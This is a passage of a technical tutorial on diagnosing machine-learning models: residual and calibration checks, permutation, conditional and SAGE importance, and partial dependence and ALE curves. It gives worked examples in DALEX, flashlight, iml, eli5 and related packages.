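| Outside the centre | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Central | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| All | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The formula is calibrated overall and by location, but not by size. A buyer who used it to bid on small flats would bid one unit too low every time.

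For a yes/no outcome, checking calibration replaces most other residual plots. The analyst sorts people by predicted probability, cuts them into groups and compares each group's average prediction with its share of actual yeses. A chart of these values, called a reliability diagram, should follow the diagonal. Checking calibration within groups such as women, third-class passengers or one hospital's patients is just as important, since a model can be calibrated overall at every level of prediction and still predict too high for one group and too low for another. *Local-diagnostics Plots*, another chapter of the book's draft, describes a model built on one hospital's typical patients that performs badly at another hospital. The chapter applies the same idea to the nearest neighbours of a single observation.

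Small groups can look miscalibrated by chance. If 100 people each have a true 0.3 chance of a yes, anything from 21 to 39 yeses is unremarkable. Among 50 such groups, two or three will on average fall outside that range by chance, so groups that look miscalibrated are leads to follow up with more data.

### Two models of Warsaw flats

The `apartments` data in DALEX are the best-known example of what residuals add. *Datasets and models*, the book's chapter on its data, describes 1,000 simulated flats that match key characteristics of real ones in Warsaw, with prices from 1,607 to 6,595 euros per square metre, and a further 9,000 for testing. The variables are construction year, surface, floor, number of rooms and district. The data are designed to give two very different models almost the same accuracy. On the test flats, a linear regression has an RMSE of 283.1 and a random forest 283.0.

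The residuals look nothing alike. R4DS's *Apartment-prices* describes the linear model's as two separate clumps, at about −200 and 400, and suggests that the model lacks a yes/no variable. The forest's residuals centre close to zero but are skewed, because the forest seriously underestimates some flats. They are usually smaller than the linear model's, but a small fraction are very large, which is how R4DS accounts for the similar RMSEs. The chapter prints the prices and predictions for the first six test flats, and even these show most of the pattern:

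| Observed price | Linear prediction | Linear residual | Forest prediction | Forest residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,644 | 4,820 | −176 | 4,214 | 430 |
| 3,082 | 3,293 | −211 | 3,178 | −96 |
| 2,498 | 2,718 | −220 | 2,696 | −198 |
| 2,735 | 2,923 | −188 | 2,745 | −10 |
| 2,781 | 2,974 | −193 | 2,951 | −170 |
| 2,936 | 2,527 | 409 | 2,999 | −63 |

The linear model's prediction is about 200 too high in five cases and about 400 too low in one. The forest is closer in five of the six cases, and its largest error is on the most expensive one.

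The two clumps account for nearly all of the linear model's error. If its residuals average zero, a third of the flats must have residuals near 400 and two thirds near −200. The clumps alone would then give a mean squared error of (160,000 + 2 × 40,000) / 3 = 80,000, against an actual 80,138. The match is partly luck, because the positions of the clumps are approximate, but one missing yes/no variable explains most of the model's error. Construction year is the most plausible source of that variable, because the chapter notes a possibly non-linear relationship between it and the price, and the linear model can only fit a straight line.

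The forest errs differently, with predictions that lean towards the average. R4DS concludes this from a plot of residuals against observed prices, where the residuals are positive for expensive flats and negative for cheap ones. R-bloggers' *DALEX Stories* advises against using this forest for pricing at all, because heavily underpricing expensive flats loses money.

Some of this slope would appear with any model. The linear model's variance table in *Datasets and models* implies a variance of about 821,000 for the training prices, so R² is about 0.9 and the unavoidable slope is about 0.1. *Local-diagnostics Plots* gives better evidence that the forest is biased in places, because the forest's residuals for 25 flats with similar characteristics centre on about 500. The selection used the flats' characteristics, not their prices, so luck in the sale price can't explain the shift.

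*DALEX Stories* then builds a new linear model that combines the strengths of both and has a much lower RMSE than either. The same approach works for the four flats. The rival formula from the first section, g = 4 + 4sc, has residuals of −1, −1, 1 and 1, the opposite of f's, and averaging f and g gives the corrected formula, 2 + s + 4sc.

### Residuals in DALEX and flashlight

DALEX has two functions for whole-dataset errors, and both take an explainer. `model_performance()` calculates the losses and the quantiles of the residuals. For regression it reports the mean squared error, R² and what it calls the median absolute deviation, which is the median absolute residual. For a yes/no outcome it reports the AUC and four measures that depend on a cutoff, 0.5 by default: accuracy (the share of correct predictions), precision (the share of predicted yeses that are right), recall (the share of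 actual yeses predicted as yes) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). In *Model Performance Measures*, one random forest for Titanic survival has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.64, so it is usually right when it predicts survival but misses more than a third of the survivors.

On the same page, DALEX printed those measures for the forest, but for a logistic regression on the same people it printed a mean squared error and an R², because it treated the model as a regression rather than a classification model. *Datasets and models* prevents this by setting `type = "classification"` when it builds the explainer for its logistic regression.

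`model_diagnostics()` returns a table of residuals, predictions, outcomes and variables, and its `plot()` method puts any of them on either axis. The examples in Biecek's manual cover most of the plots above:

```r
p <- model_performance(flats_explainer)
plot(p)                                          # share of larger errors
plot(p, geom = "boxplot")                        # absolute residuals

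d <- model_diagnostics(flats_explainer)
plot(d, smooth = FALSE)                          # residuals against predictions
plot(d, variable = "s", smooth = FALSE)          # residuals against size
plot(d, variable = "y", yvariable = "y_hat",     # predicted against observed
     smooth = FALSE)
plot(d, variable = "ids", smooth = FALSE)        # residuals in row order
```

DALEX adds a smoothed trend line by default. The line is useful on real data but meaningless for four points, so the code sets `smooth = FALSE`. For a yes/no outcome, the line is the main thing to check because it shows the average residual at each predicted probability. The plot in row order matters when the rows are in time order, since a drift shows that the model is going out of date. The third plot of `d` puts the observed price on the horizontal axis, so it has the built-in slope described above. Swapping the two names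 avoids that. Biecek's manual also documents `show_outliers`, which labels the largest residuals in the boxplot so the analyst can look up those cases. Python's dalex has methods with the same two names.

flashlight approaches the subject through groups. It has no separate diagnostics object, and its functions take the flashlight itself:

```r
flats$price <- price
fl <- flashlight::flashlight(
  model = f, data = flats, y = "price", label = "flats",
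  predict_function = function(m, X) m(X))

flashlight::light_performance(fl, by = "s")
flashlight::light_profile(fl, v = "s", type = "residual")
flashlight::light_scatter(fl, v = "s", type = "residual")
```

`light_performance()` calculates the metrics stored in the object, here the default RMSE, for each size of flat. It gives 1 for both small and large flats, which does not reveal the bias because RMSE ignores the sign of the errors. `light_profile()` with `type = "residual"` averages the residuals at each value of the variable and gives 1 and −1. With `type = "response"` and `type = "predicted"`, it gives the average outcomes and predictions, which together make a calibration chart. `light_scatter()` draws individual rows, so it can show clumps and outliers that an average would hide.

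Case weights can change the mean residual. If the large central flat represents five flats in the city, as in the earlier example, the weighted mean residual is (1 + 1 − 1 − 5) / 8 = −0.5. The formula's predictions are right on average across the four rows but half a unit too high on average across the city.

### auditor

R users who want more than these functions can turn to auditor, a package by Alicja Gosiewska and Biecek devoted to model errors. It starts from a DALEX explainer, so there is nothing new to connect. `model_residual()` converts the explainer, and from then on auditor's own functions do the work:

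```r
library(auditor)
r <- model_residual(in_dalex)
plot_residual(r, variable = "_y_hat_", nlabel = 10)
plot_residual_density(r)
```

The first plot labels the ten most outlying observations. The second shows the distribution of the raw residuals. According to ModelOriented's *Model residuals audit*, if most residuals are not concentrated around zero, the predictions are probably biased. This plot is most useful for cases like the Warsaw linear model, whose residuals form two clumps. For the yes/no outcome in `in_dalex`, two clumps are normal and mean little.

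auditor also has checks that return numbers, which suit automatic reports better than charts do. According to ModelOriented, `check_residuals_outliers()` lists the rows with the lowest and highest standardised residuals, five of each by default, and `check_residuals_autocorrelation()` tests whether neighbouring rows have related residuals. Such a relation is common when rows follow each other in time, and often means that the model lacks something that changes slowly, such as the season or the state of the market.

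### iml, eli5 and Python

Neither iml nor eli5 draws residual plots. iml's classes cover importance, effect curves, interactions, surrogate trees, local models and Shapley values. eli5 covers model weights, single predictions and permutation importance. An iml user can compute residuals in one line by subtracting `predictor$predict()` from the outcomes, or build a DALEX explainer from the same model and data and use the functions above. An eli5 user normally has scikit-learn at hand already, and scikit-learn has had a `PredictionErrorDisplay` since version 1.2:

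```python
from sklearn.metrics import PredictionErrorDisplay

PredictionErrorDisplay.from_predictions(
    y_test, y_pred, kind="residual_vs_predicted")
```

The other option for `kind`, `"actual_vs_predicted"`, plots actual values against predictions, with the predictions on the horizontal axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points should follow the diagonal. This display is for numeric outcomes. For yes/no outcomes, scikit-learn's `CalibrationDisplay` draws a reliability diagram.

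Neither display splits the errors by group. The Python package model-diagnostics, by Christian Lorentzen, was made for that job:

```python
from model_diagnostics.calibration import compute_bias, plot_bias

size      = [1, 1, 3, 3]
observed  = [3, 7, 5, 17]
predicted = [2, 6, 6, 18]
compute_bias(y_obs=observed, y_pred=predicted, feature=size)
```

The result has one row per group, with the average bias, the number of observations, a standard error and a p-value. `plot_bias()` plots these results with confidence intervals. The p-values and intervals help with small groups by showing which deviations are larger than chance would produce. The package accepts case weights and bins numeric variables with many values. It measures bias as predicted minus observed, so the small flats get −1 and the large ones 1, with the opposite sign to the residuals in DALEX and flashlight.

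## Ranking variables by importance

Permutation importance ranks a model's variables by how much worse its predictions become when each variable's values are shuffled among the rows. If shuffling a variable barely changes the loss, the model makes little use of it. Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later extended it to models of any kind.

### The algorithm

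1. Calculate the loss on the data as they are.
2. Shuffle one variable's column among the rows. Leave the other columns and the observed outcomes alone.
3. Run the model on the altered data, without retraining it, and calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times and average the new losses.
5. Subtract the original loss from that average. The result is the variable's importance.
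6. Restore the column and move on to the next variable.

In symbols, with L for the loss function, E for an average over the data, x̃ⱼ for the shuffled variable and x₋ⱼ for all the others:

PFI(j) = E[ L(y, f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

For the four flats, the clearest shuffle gives every flat the other size, or the other location:

| Flat (s, c) | Observed price | Prediction with the other size | Squared error | Prediction with the other location | Squared error |
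|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | 18 | 121 | 2 | 25 |
| (3, 0) | 5 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 169 |
| (3, 1) | 17 | 6 | 121 | 6 | 121 |
| Mean | | | 65 | | 81 |

The mean squared error was 1 before the swap, so the importance is 64 for size and 80 for location. The model relies a little more on location.

The two scores, 64 and 80, sum to 144, which overstates the variables' joint importance, since swapping size and location together raises the loss by only 112, to 113. The term 4sc in the formula depends on both variables, so both scores include the increase in loss from disrupting it.

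### Four choices

**Number of shuffles.** A real shuffle is random and rarely swaps every value. The two 1s and two 3s in the size column can fall on the four rows in six equally likely ways. One changes nothing, one swaps every size, and four swap half of them. On average the loss rises to 33 for size and 41 for location, so a package run on the flats would report about half the importances above, in the same order. With a single shuffle, there is a one-in-six chance that size appears to have no importance. Results vary much less between shuffles on larger datasets, but variables with similar importance can still change order. In *Variable's Importance*, a draft chapter of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, moving from one shuffle to ten changed the order of two family-size variables in a forest trained on the Titanic data.

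When the loss is 1 − AUC, only the order of the predicted probabilities matters. If shuffling cuts a survivor's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the loss does not change as long as the survivor still ranks above the same victims. Log loss would increase. Both losses are valid, but the choice should suit the model's purpose.

Permutation importance runs the model on the full dataset for every shuffle of every variable, so 30 variables with 10 shuffles each take 300 runs. Using a sample of the rows is faster but makes the importance estimates noisier.

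Computing importance on held-out data keeps memorised noise out of the ranking, but training data can still be useful. ELI5's *Permutation Importance* notes that training data let an analyst inspect the model, but don't show which variables matter for generalisation. If a variable scores high on training data and near zero on held-out data, the model has overfitted to it.

### Different numbers for the same calculation

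The four packages shuffle columns, but their default outputs can't be compared directly. The last row of the table shows the output each would give for the flats if the shuffle swapped every value.

| | DALEX | flashlight | iml | eli5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | `model_parts()` | `light_importance()` | `FeatureImp$new()` | `PermutationImportance()` |
| Number reported | Loss after shuffling | Rise in loss | Loss after shuffling divided by loss before | Fall in score |
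| Default loss or score | RMSE, 1 − AUC or cross-entropy | First metric in the object, normally RMSE | None; the analyst must name one | The model's own score, such as R² |
| Shuffles | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rows | New sample of up to 1,000 for each shuffle | All | All | All |
| Summary | Mean | Mean | Median | Mean |
| Score of an unused variable | The model's ordinary loss | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Size and location in the flats | 8.06 and 9 | 7.06 and 8 | 65 and 81 (with mean squared error) | 2.21 and 2.76 |

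The source code of *model parts* treats DALEX's default type, `"variable_importance"`, as another name for `"raw"`, which reports the loss itself rather than a difference in loss. The table it returns starts with a row called `_full_model_`, the ordinary loss, and ends with `_baseline_`, the loss after shuffling the observed outcomes instead of a variable. The chart is easier to read than the table because each bar starts at the ordinary loss and its length is the difference. Analysts who call `feature_importance()` directly get different defaults. According to *Feature Importance*, the source code that computes the importance, the function uses all rows, and RMSE even for a classifier. Python's dalex has the same default losses as the R package for regression and two-class outcomes, according to *Step 6. Variable-importance*.

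When iml reports importance as a ratio of losses, a value of 1 means that the variable contributes nothing, but it is easy to misread as a small positive effect. According to its changelog, iml once offered only the ratio, and R Documentation's *Feature importance* now also lists `compare = "difference"`. Ratios become unstable when the original loss is tiny. The corrected formula for the flats, 2 + s + 4sc, has a loss of zero, so its ratios are undefined.

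eli5 uses scores, where higher is better, and reports how far the score falls. scikit-learn's own permutation function follows the same convention. For R², the fall is the rise in mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, which is 64/29 for size. It can therefore exceed 1, although R² itself cannot.

The linear model of Warsaw prices from *Variable’s Importance* shows three of these scales side by side. Its RMSE before shuffling is 281.8.

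| Variable | RMSE after shuffling | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | 1,018.9 | 737.0 | 3.62 |
| Surface | 614.4 | 332.6 | 2.18 |
| Floor | 486.1 | 204.2 | 1.72 |
| Number of rooms | 293.8 | 12.0 | 1.04 |
| Construction year | 281.8 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The order is the same in every column because each column subtracts or divides by the same number. Construction year scores zero, although it is the most plausible source of the two clumps in this model's residuals. The score is accurate for the model, which fits a nearly flat line to the year, but it is not evidence that the year has no effect on prices. An analyst who dropped the variable because of this table would lose the best chance of improving the model.

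With explicit settings, all four packages report the same quantity. This code asks each for the rise in log loss over 20 shuffles of all rows, using the Titanic objects built earlier:

```r
logloss <- function(observed, predicted) {
  p <- pmin(pmax(predicted, 0.001), 0.999)
  -mean(observed * log(p) + (1 - observed) * log(1 - p))
}

DALEX::model_parts(in_dalex, loss_function = logloss,
                   type = "difference", N = NULL, B = 20)

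flashlight::light_importance(in_flashlight, m_repetitions = 20,
  metric = list(logloss = function(actual, predicted, w = NULL, ...)
    logloss(actual, predicted)))

iml::FeatureImp$new(in_iml, loss = logloss,
                    compare = "difference", n.repetitions = 20)
```

```python
from eli5.sklearn import PermutationImportance

perm = PermutationImportance(py_forest, scoring="neg_log_loss", n_iter=20)
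perm.fit(X_test, y_test).feature_importances_
```

DALEX (through `variable_groups`) and iml (through `features`) can also shuffle several columns together. On the Titanic, fare and class both reflect a passenger's wealth, and one score for the pair is often more informative than two separate ones.

### Importances built into the model

eli5's `show_weights()` usually shows something else entirely: a linear model's coefficients, or the importances that a tree library stored during training. Tree importances typically measure gain: each time a tree splits on a variable, the training loss falls by some amount, and the library adds up or averages these reductions. No shuffling takes place and no test data enter the calculation.

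Such numbers are instant and exact, but a coefficient depends on the variable's units. Measuring a flat's size in square feet instead of square metres divides its coefficient by almost 11. Gain is calculated on the training data, so it credits splits on noise. Hooker and Mentch (2019) add in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that gain can favour variables with many possible split points, such as an exact fare, over those with few, such as a yes/no variable. `show_weights()` also accepts a fitted `PermutationImportance` object and displays permutation scores in the same layout, so a screenshot of an eli5 table needs a caption that names the method.

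### The objection: impossible rows

Hooker and Mentch criticize permutation importance itself. Shuffling a column breaks its link with the outcome, as intended, but also its links with the other columns. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, the shuffled data contain pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The model was not trained on such rows, so its predictions for them are extrapolations, and the importance score averages over them.

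This problem doesn't arise with the four flats because they include every combination of size and location. In the Warsaw data, the number of rooms is correlated with surface area, so shuffling produces tiny flats with many rooms.

Hooker and Mentch show the mechanism with an outcome that equals x1 plus noise. A second variable, x2, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The data lie along a diagonal band, and a random forest trained on them predicts well there. The corners, where one variable is high and the other low, are empty. A tree makes predictions in a corner by extending a leaf from one end of the band. Depending on the splits, the leaf comes from the end with a similar x1 or the end with a similar x2, so the forest's predictions in the corners vary with x2. Shuffling x2 moves many rows into those corners, which gives this irrelevant variable a positive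 score.

They also simulated an outcome with ten variables and known coefficients, and gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks then ranked x1 and x2 above three other variables with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order. When the variables were independent, all the models ranked them the same way. So the distortion requires both correlated variables and a flexible model, which is a very common combination. More data helped when the correlation was weak, but at high correlations it only reduced the bias.

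### Conditional importance and refitting

One remedy is to replace the variable with values that are plausible given the rest of the row. Conditional importance, CFI, has the same formula as permutation importance, but x̃ⱼ now comes from the distribution of xⱼ given x₋ⱼ:

CFI(j) = E[ L(y, f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ], with x̃ⱼ drawn from P(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)

A man's pregnancy status then always stays "no". The other remedy is to train a second model, f₋ⱼ, without the variable and compare the two losses. This is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO:

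LOCO(j) = E[ L(y, f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

Both remedies need an extra model, either of xⱼ given the other variables or of the outcome without xⱼ. For this reason, the 2021 journal version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, with S. Zhou as third author, is subtitled "there is no free variable importance".

Drawing plausible values is the hard part. A simple method predicts xⱼ from the other variables, shuffles the residuals and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the observed range. They avoid this by first converting each variable to normal scores, which depend only on the ranks of its values, then shuffling the residuals and converting back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the variables depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution, which may not be true of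 real data.

Both remedies, conditional importance and refitting, also measure something different from permutation importance. Suppose a city had only two of the four flats, the small one outside the centre and the large one inside it. Swapping either their sizes or their locations produces a large flat outside the centre and a small central one, neither of which exists. The mean squared error rises to 65, so each variable scores 64. Under conditional importance, both variables score 0, because each determines the other and the only plausible replacement for a flat's value is the one it already has. Refitting the model without size doesn't increase the error either, because location carries the same information. Shuffling the two columns together, however, raises the error by 224.

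Plain permutation measures how strongly the fitted model uses each variable, but it creates impossible rows of data. Conditional importance and refitting measure what a variable adds to the others, so two near-duplicates can both score close to zero even when the pair is essential. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect, and their most reliable check for it is to remove or shuffle pairs of variables together and retrain the model.

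*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) allows choices between permutation and conditional importance. The analyst picks a set of variables, and the replacement values preserve the shuffled variable's links with that set only. An empty set gives plain permutation importance, and the set of all other variables gives conditional importance. For example, an analyst could measure what the Titanic fare adds once class is known, without conditioning on any other variable.

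The choice of method can affect which variables an analyst keeps. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 variables with a random forest. Temperature ranked high under the forest's built-in permutation importance but low when they shuffled each variable, retrained the forest and measured the loss. An analyst using the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher with retraining.

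### A simulation with one irrelevant, correlated variable

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) present *xplainfi*, an R package that offers all of these methods, and test it on 5,000 rows of data generated from a known formula. The outcome is 2x1 + x3 plus a little noise. The variable x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but is not in the formula, and x4 is independent noise. The model is a random forest and the loss is squared error.

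| Variable | Plain permutation | Conditional | p-value | Refitting | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (coefficient 2) | 6.67 | 3.06 | < 0.001 | 0.75 | < 0.001 |
| x2 (correlated with x1) | 0.152 | 0.0036 | 0.11 | 0.0023 | < 0.001 |
| x3 (coefficient 1) | 1.82 | 1.87 | < 0.001 | 0.50 | < 0.001 |
| x4 (noise) | 0.00002 | 0.00015 | 0.40 | 0.0041 | < 0.001 |

Plain permutation gives x2 an importance of about 0.15. That is 2% of the score for x1 but thousands of times the score for x4, so a reader of the chart could reasonably conclude that x2 has a weak but real influence. The conditional test replaces each variable with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no information of its own about the outcome. It reduces the importance of x2 to about 0.004, which is compatible with zero.

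The conditional score for x1 is less than half its permutation score, although x1's effect is unchanged. The size of the drop follows from Hooker and Mentch's theorems. For a least-squares linear model and squared error, the expected permutation importance is 2β² times the variable's variance, where β is its coefficient. Conditional importance uses only the part of that variance that the other variables can't predict. If the variables have a variance of 1, x1 should score 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 under plain permutation and 2 × 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 2.88 under conditional sampling, and x3 should score 2 under both. The forest's scores are close to these.

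The refitting test finds x4 highly significant even though it is noise. A likely reason is a default in ranger, the software that fits the forest. At each split, ranger considers a random subset of the variables, whose size is the square root of their number, rounded down. That means two variables out of four but only one out of three, so removing any variable, even a useless one, makes the forest cruder. Hooker and Mentch prefer to shuffle the variable and retrain, which keeps the number of variables the same. With 5,000 rows, a test can detect a tiny artefact of this kind, so the size of a score matters as much as its p-value. The refitting scores also appear to be medians over rows, not means, so their sizes can't be compared with those in the other columns.

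Importance scores also depend on the model. With gradient-boosted trees instead of a forest, and R² as the measure, x1 scored 1.62 and x2 scored 0.001, so x2's share was under 0.1%. The forest relies on x2 more because x1 isn't among the candidate variables at some of its splits.

### SAGE: dividing up the total

Permutation scores overlap for the flats, and conditional scores can miss shared information. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides a model's total gain in accuracy among its variables without overlap. It starts with a prediction that uses no variables, adds the variables one at a time, and records how much each reduces the loss. Each reduction depends on the order in which the variables are added, so SAGE averages over all orders.

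With no variables, the prediction is 8 for every flat, the baseline used earlier for R², and the loss (mean squared error) is 29. If only the size is known, the prediction is the model's average over both locations, 4 for small flats and 12 for large ones, and the loss is 21. If only the location is known, the loss is 13. If both are known, the loss is 1.

| Order | Reduction from size | Reduction from location |
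|---|---|---|
| Size first | 29 − 21 = 8 | 21 − 1 = 20 |
| Location first | 13 − 1 = 12 | 29 − 13 = 16 |
| Average | 10 | 18 |

The scores, 10 and 18, sum to 28, exactly the improvement from 29 to 1. In general, with v(S) for the reduction in loss when the model knows the variables in a set S, and p for the number of variables:

SAGE(j) = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that leaves out j

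A model with 20 variables has more than a million sets of variables to evaluate, so software samples random orders of adding the variables instead. With 100 orders, xplainfi evaluates 2,001 sets, and it can stop early once the estimates settle. The marginal version of SAGE can still create impossible rows, as in the flats example, because it averages over the unknown variables as if they were independent of the known ones. The conditional version draws plausible values for the unknown variables, but it needs the same extra model as CFI.

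### One fitted model or a learning method

The rival formula for the flats, g = 4 + 4sc, has the same loss as f. Swapping locations raises its loss to 81, as before, but swapping sizes raises it only to 41, against 65 for f. A claim such as "size has an importance of 64" is therefore about one formula. Burk and colleagues separate three things an analyst may want to know:

- how much this fitted model depends on a variable (model importance);
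- how much models from a given method, such as a random forest with 500 trees, depend on it when trained on new samples of the same size (learner importance);
- how much the best possible prediction would depend on it.

Someone auditing a credit model already in use wants model importance. A researcher who writes that a gene matters for a disease usually means something closer to the last kind of importance, and a ranking from a single random forest is weak evidence for that claim.

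Learner importance requires training many models, each on a different part of the data, and averaging their scores on the rows left out. DALEX, flashlight and iml can't do this on their own, because their explainer objects contain a trained model but no instructions for training another. eli5 can do it with `PermutationImportance`. According to its source code, setting `cv=5` trains five models and averages their importances, so the result doesn't describe any one of them.

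The same design is one reason the general toolkits don't offer confidence intervals. They do show a spread: DALEX draws boxplots, iml gives the 5% and 95% quantiles, eli5 gives a standard deviation, and flashlight gives standard errors if there is more than one shuffle. For a single fitted model, these mostly measure the randomness of shuffling. R Documentation's *light_importance* states this for flashlight's standard errors. More shuffles shrink those standard errors towards zero, even if the test set has only 50 rows and retraining would change the model considerably.

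An interval for a single model is fairly easy to calculate if the loss is an average over rows, as with mean squared error and log loss. The analyst averages each test row's rise in loss over the shuffles, then computes the standard error of these averages across rows. This doesn't work directly for RMSE or 1 − AUC, DALEX's two most common defaults, because neither is an average of row losses.

Intervals for a learning method are harder to get right. The training sets overlap, so the models resemble each other, and treating their scores as independent makes the intervals much too narrow. Burk and colleagues widen the intervals with a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, using around 15 rounds of retraining, but say the coverage is still imperfect. They add that few methods have been studied well enough to put in a general package, and they prefer not to expose users to untested ones.

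An interval also covers only what its importance score measures. For the boosted trees in the simulation, the corrected interval for x2 runs from 0.0005 to 0.0017 and excludes zero. Those trees do use x2 very slightly, so the interval is right, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that x2 affects the outcome.

### xplainfi, vip and vimp

xplainfi is one of three R packages that specialise in importance. It covers plain, conditional and relative importance, refitting with or without groups of variables, and both versions of SAGE. It can work on one fitted model or retrain in each round, and it provides statistical tests and confidence intervals. Its conditional methods can draw plausible values in several ways. The fastest assumes normal distributions and works only for numeric variables, while a slower one uses adversarial random forests and also handles categorical ones. In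 a demonstration on penguin data, the slower method replaced one bird's body mass of 3,750 grams with 4,298, a value drawn to fit its island, bill and other characteristics. xplainfi works only with models from the mlr3 framework and draws no charts.

vip takes a fitted model and offers four methods, which its manual on CRAN names `"model"`, `"firm"`, `"permute"` and `"shap"`. The first extracts the importances built into the model, and `"permute"` shuffles columns. `"firm"` measures how much a variable's effect curve varies, so a flat curve means no importance. `"shap"` averages the absolute contributions of a variable to individual predictions. Neither of these last two methods looks at the observed outcomes. A variable that moves the predictions a great deal in the wrong direction scores high on both, whereas its permutation importance would be negative.

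vimp is built for statistical inference about the outcome itself. For each set of variables it trains a combination of several kinds of model, chosen to come as close as possible to the best prediction. What vimp calls conditional importance is the refitting method, LOCO, not the conditional sampling described above. Its marginal importance compares a model that has only the one variable with a model that has none. It also has a Shapley-based measure that resembles SAGE but retrains for each set of variables instead of averaging over the missing ones. Of the R packages that Burk and colleagues compared, only vimp and xplainfi give confidence intervals and tests.

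## Showing how predictions change with a variable

Effect curves show the direction and shape of a variable's effect, which an importance score does not. The score of 64 for size would be the same whether predicted prices rose with size, fell with it, or did one and then the other.

### Individual profiles

An individual profile is the curve of one observation's prediction as one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Packages also call it a ceteris paribus profile (Latin for "other things equal") or an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For row i and variable j,

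ICEᵢ(z) = f(z, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

where z is the value given to variable j and x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the row's own values of all the other variables. To compute it, the software copies the row once for each value on a grid, writes the grid value into the copy, runs the model on the copies and joins the predictions with a line.

In the four-flat example, the profile for size rises from 2 to 6 for flats outside the centre and from 6 to 18 for central flats.

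For a categorical variable, the profile is drawn as a set of bars. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter in a draft of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, uses the example of Henry, a 47-year-old man who travelled first class on the Titanic with a fare of 25. A random forest predicts that he had a 0.246 chance of survival. Changing his class to second lowers the prediction to 0.054, and changing it to "deck crew" raises it to 0.454. But deck crew did not pay fares, so the last bar is based on an impossible combination of values.

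### Partial dependence

Partial dependence is the average of the individual profiles over a dataset:

PD(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

1. Choose a grid of values for the variable.
2. Write the first grid value into every row of the data.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for each grid value and join the averages.

| Size | Prediction outside the centre | Prediction in the centre | Partial dependence |
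|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

The average curve rises by 8, but no individual flat's profile rises by that amount. The average hides an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

An average can also hide an effect. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in x2 when x3 is negative and rises by 5 when x3 is positive. When they fitted gradient-boosted trees to the data, the partial dependence on x2 was nearly flat, as if x2 had no effect, while the individual profiles formed a clear X shape.

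Individual profiles that start at different heights are hard to compare by eye, so Goldstein and colleagues suggest subtracting each curve's starting value. The centred profiles for the flats run from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 12, which makes the interaction plain. If a variable has no interactions, all its centred profiles coincide. The team applied this to a random forest that predicts median house prices in Boston census tracts. The partial dependence on the age of the homes was almost flat, but the centred profiles fanned out in both directions, by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring them by the number of rooms suggested that this was because predicted prices rose with age in tracts with larger homes and fell in tracts with smaller ones.

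When there are too many lines to read, an analyst can average them within groups. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, from the same draft textbook, does this for the forest that predicts Warsaw flat prices. The forest's partial dependence on construction year is U-shaped, with the highest predicted prices for very old and very new flats. The shape is similar in every district and in the three clusters that an algorithm finds among the individual profiles. The linear model missed this U, which explains why construction year had zero importance in that model and is consistent with the two clumps in its residuals. Adding a variable that marks the middle decades, whose flats are cheaper, would let the linear model use construction year.

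### When variables are correlated

Suppose, as in the discussion of conditional importance, that the city has only two flats, (1, 0) and (3, 1). Partial dependence on size is still 4 at size 1 and 12 at size 3. But the 4 averages the predictions for the real small flat and for a small central flat that isn't in the data, and the 12 averages those for the real large flat and for a large flat outside the centre that isn't in the data either. Half of the predictions behind the curve are for flats that don't exist, so the curve, like permutation importance, depends on the model's extrapolations.

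A local-dependence profile, or M plot, averages only the predictions for rows with a nearby value of the variable. For the two flats it gives 2 and 18, a rise of 16, because the large flat is also in a different location. Molnar's chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* gives the example of a house-price model that uses only the number of rooms. Its M plot for living area would still rise, since larger houses have more rooms.

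### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed averaging differences between predictions instead of the predictions themselves. A difference taken within one row cancels whatever the row's other variables add on their own. Accumulated local effects (ALE) are built from these small differences:

ALE(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zₖ₋₁, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ] − constant

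The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains z. The inner sum runs over the nₖ rows whose own value lies in interval k, which stretches from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ.

1. Cut the variable's range into intervals, usually at quantiles, so that each holds about the same number of rows.
2. For each row, predict with the variable at the upper edge of the row's interval and again at the lower edge, and subtract.
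3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
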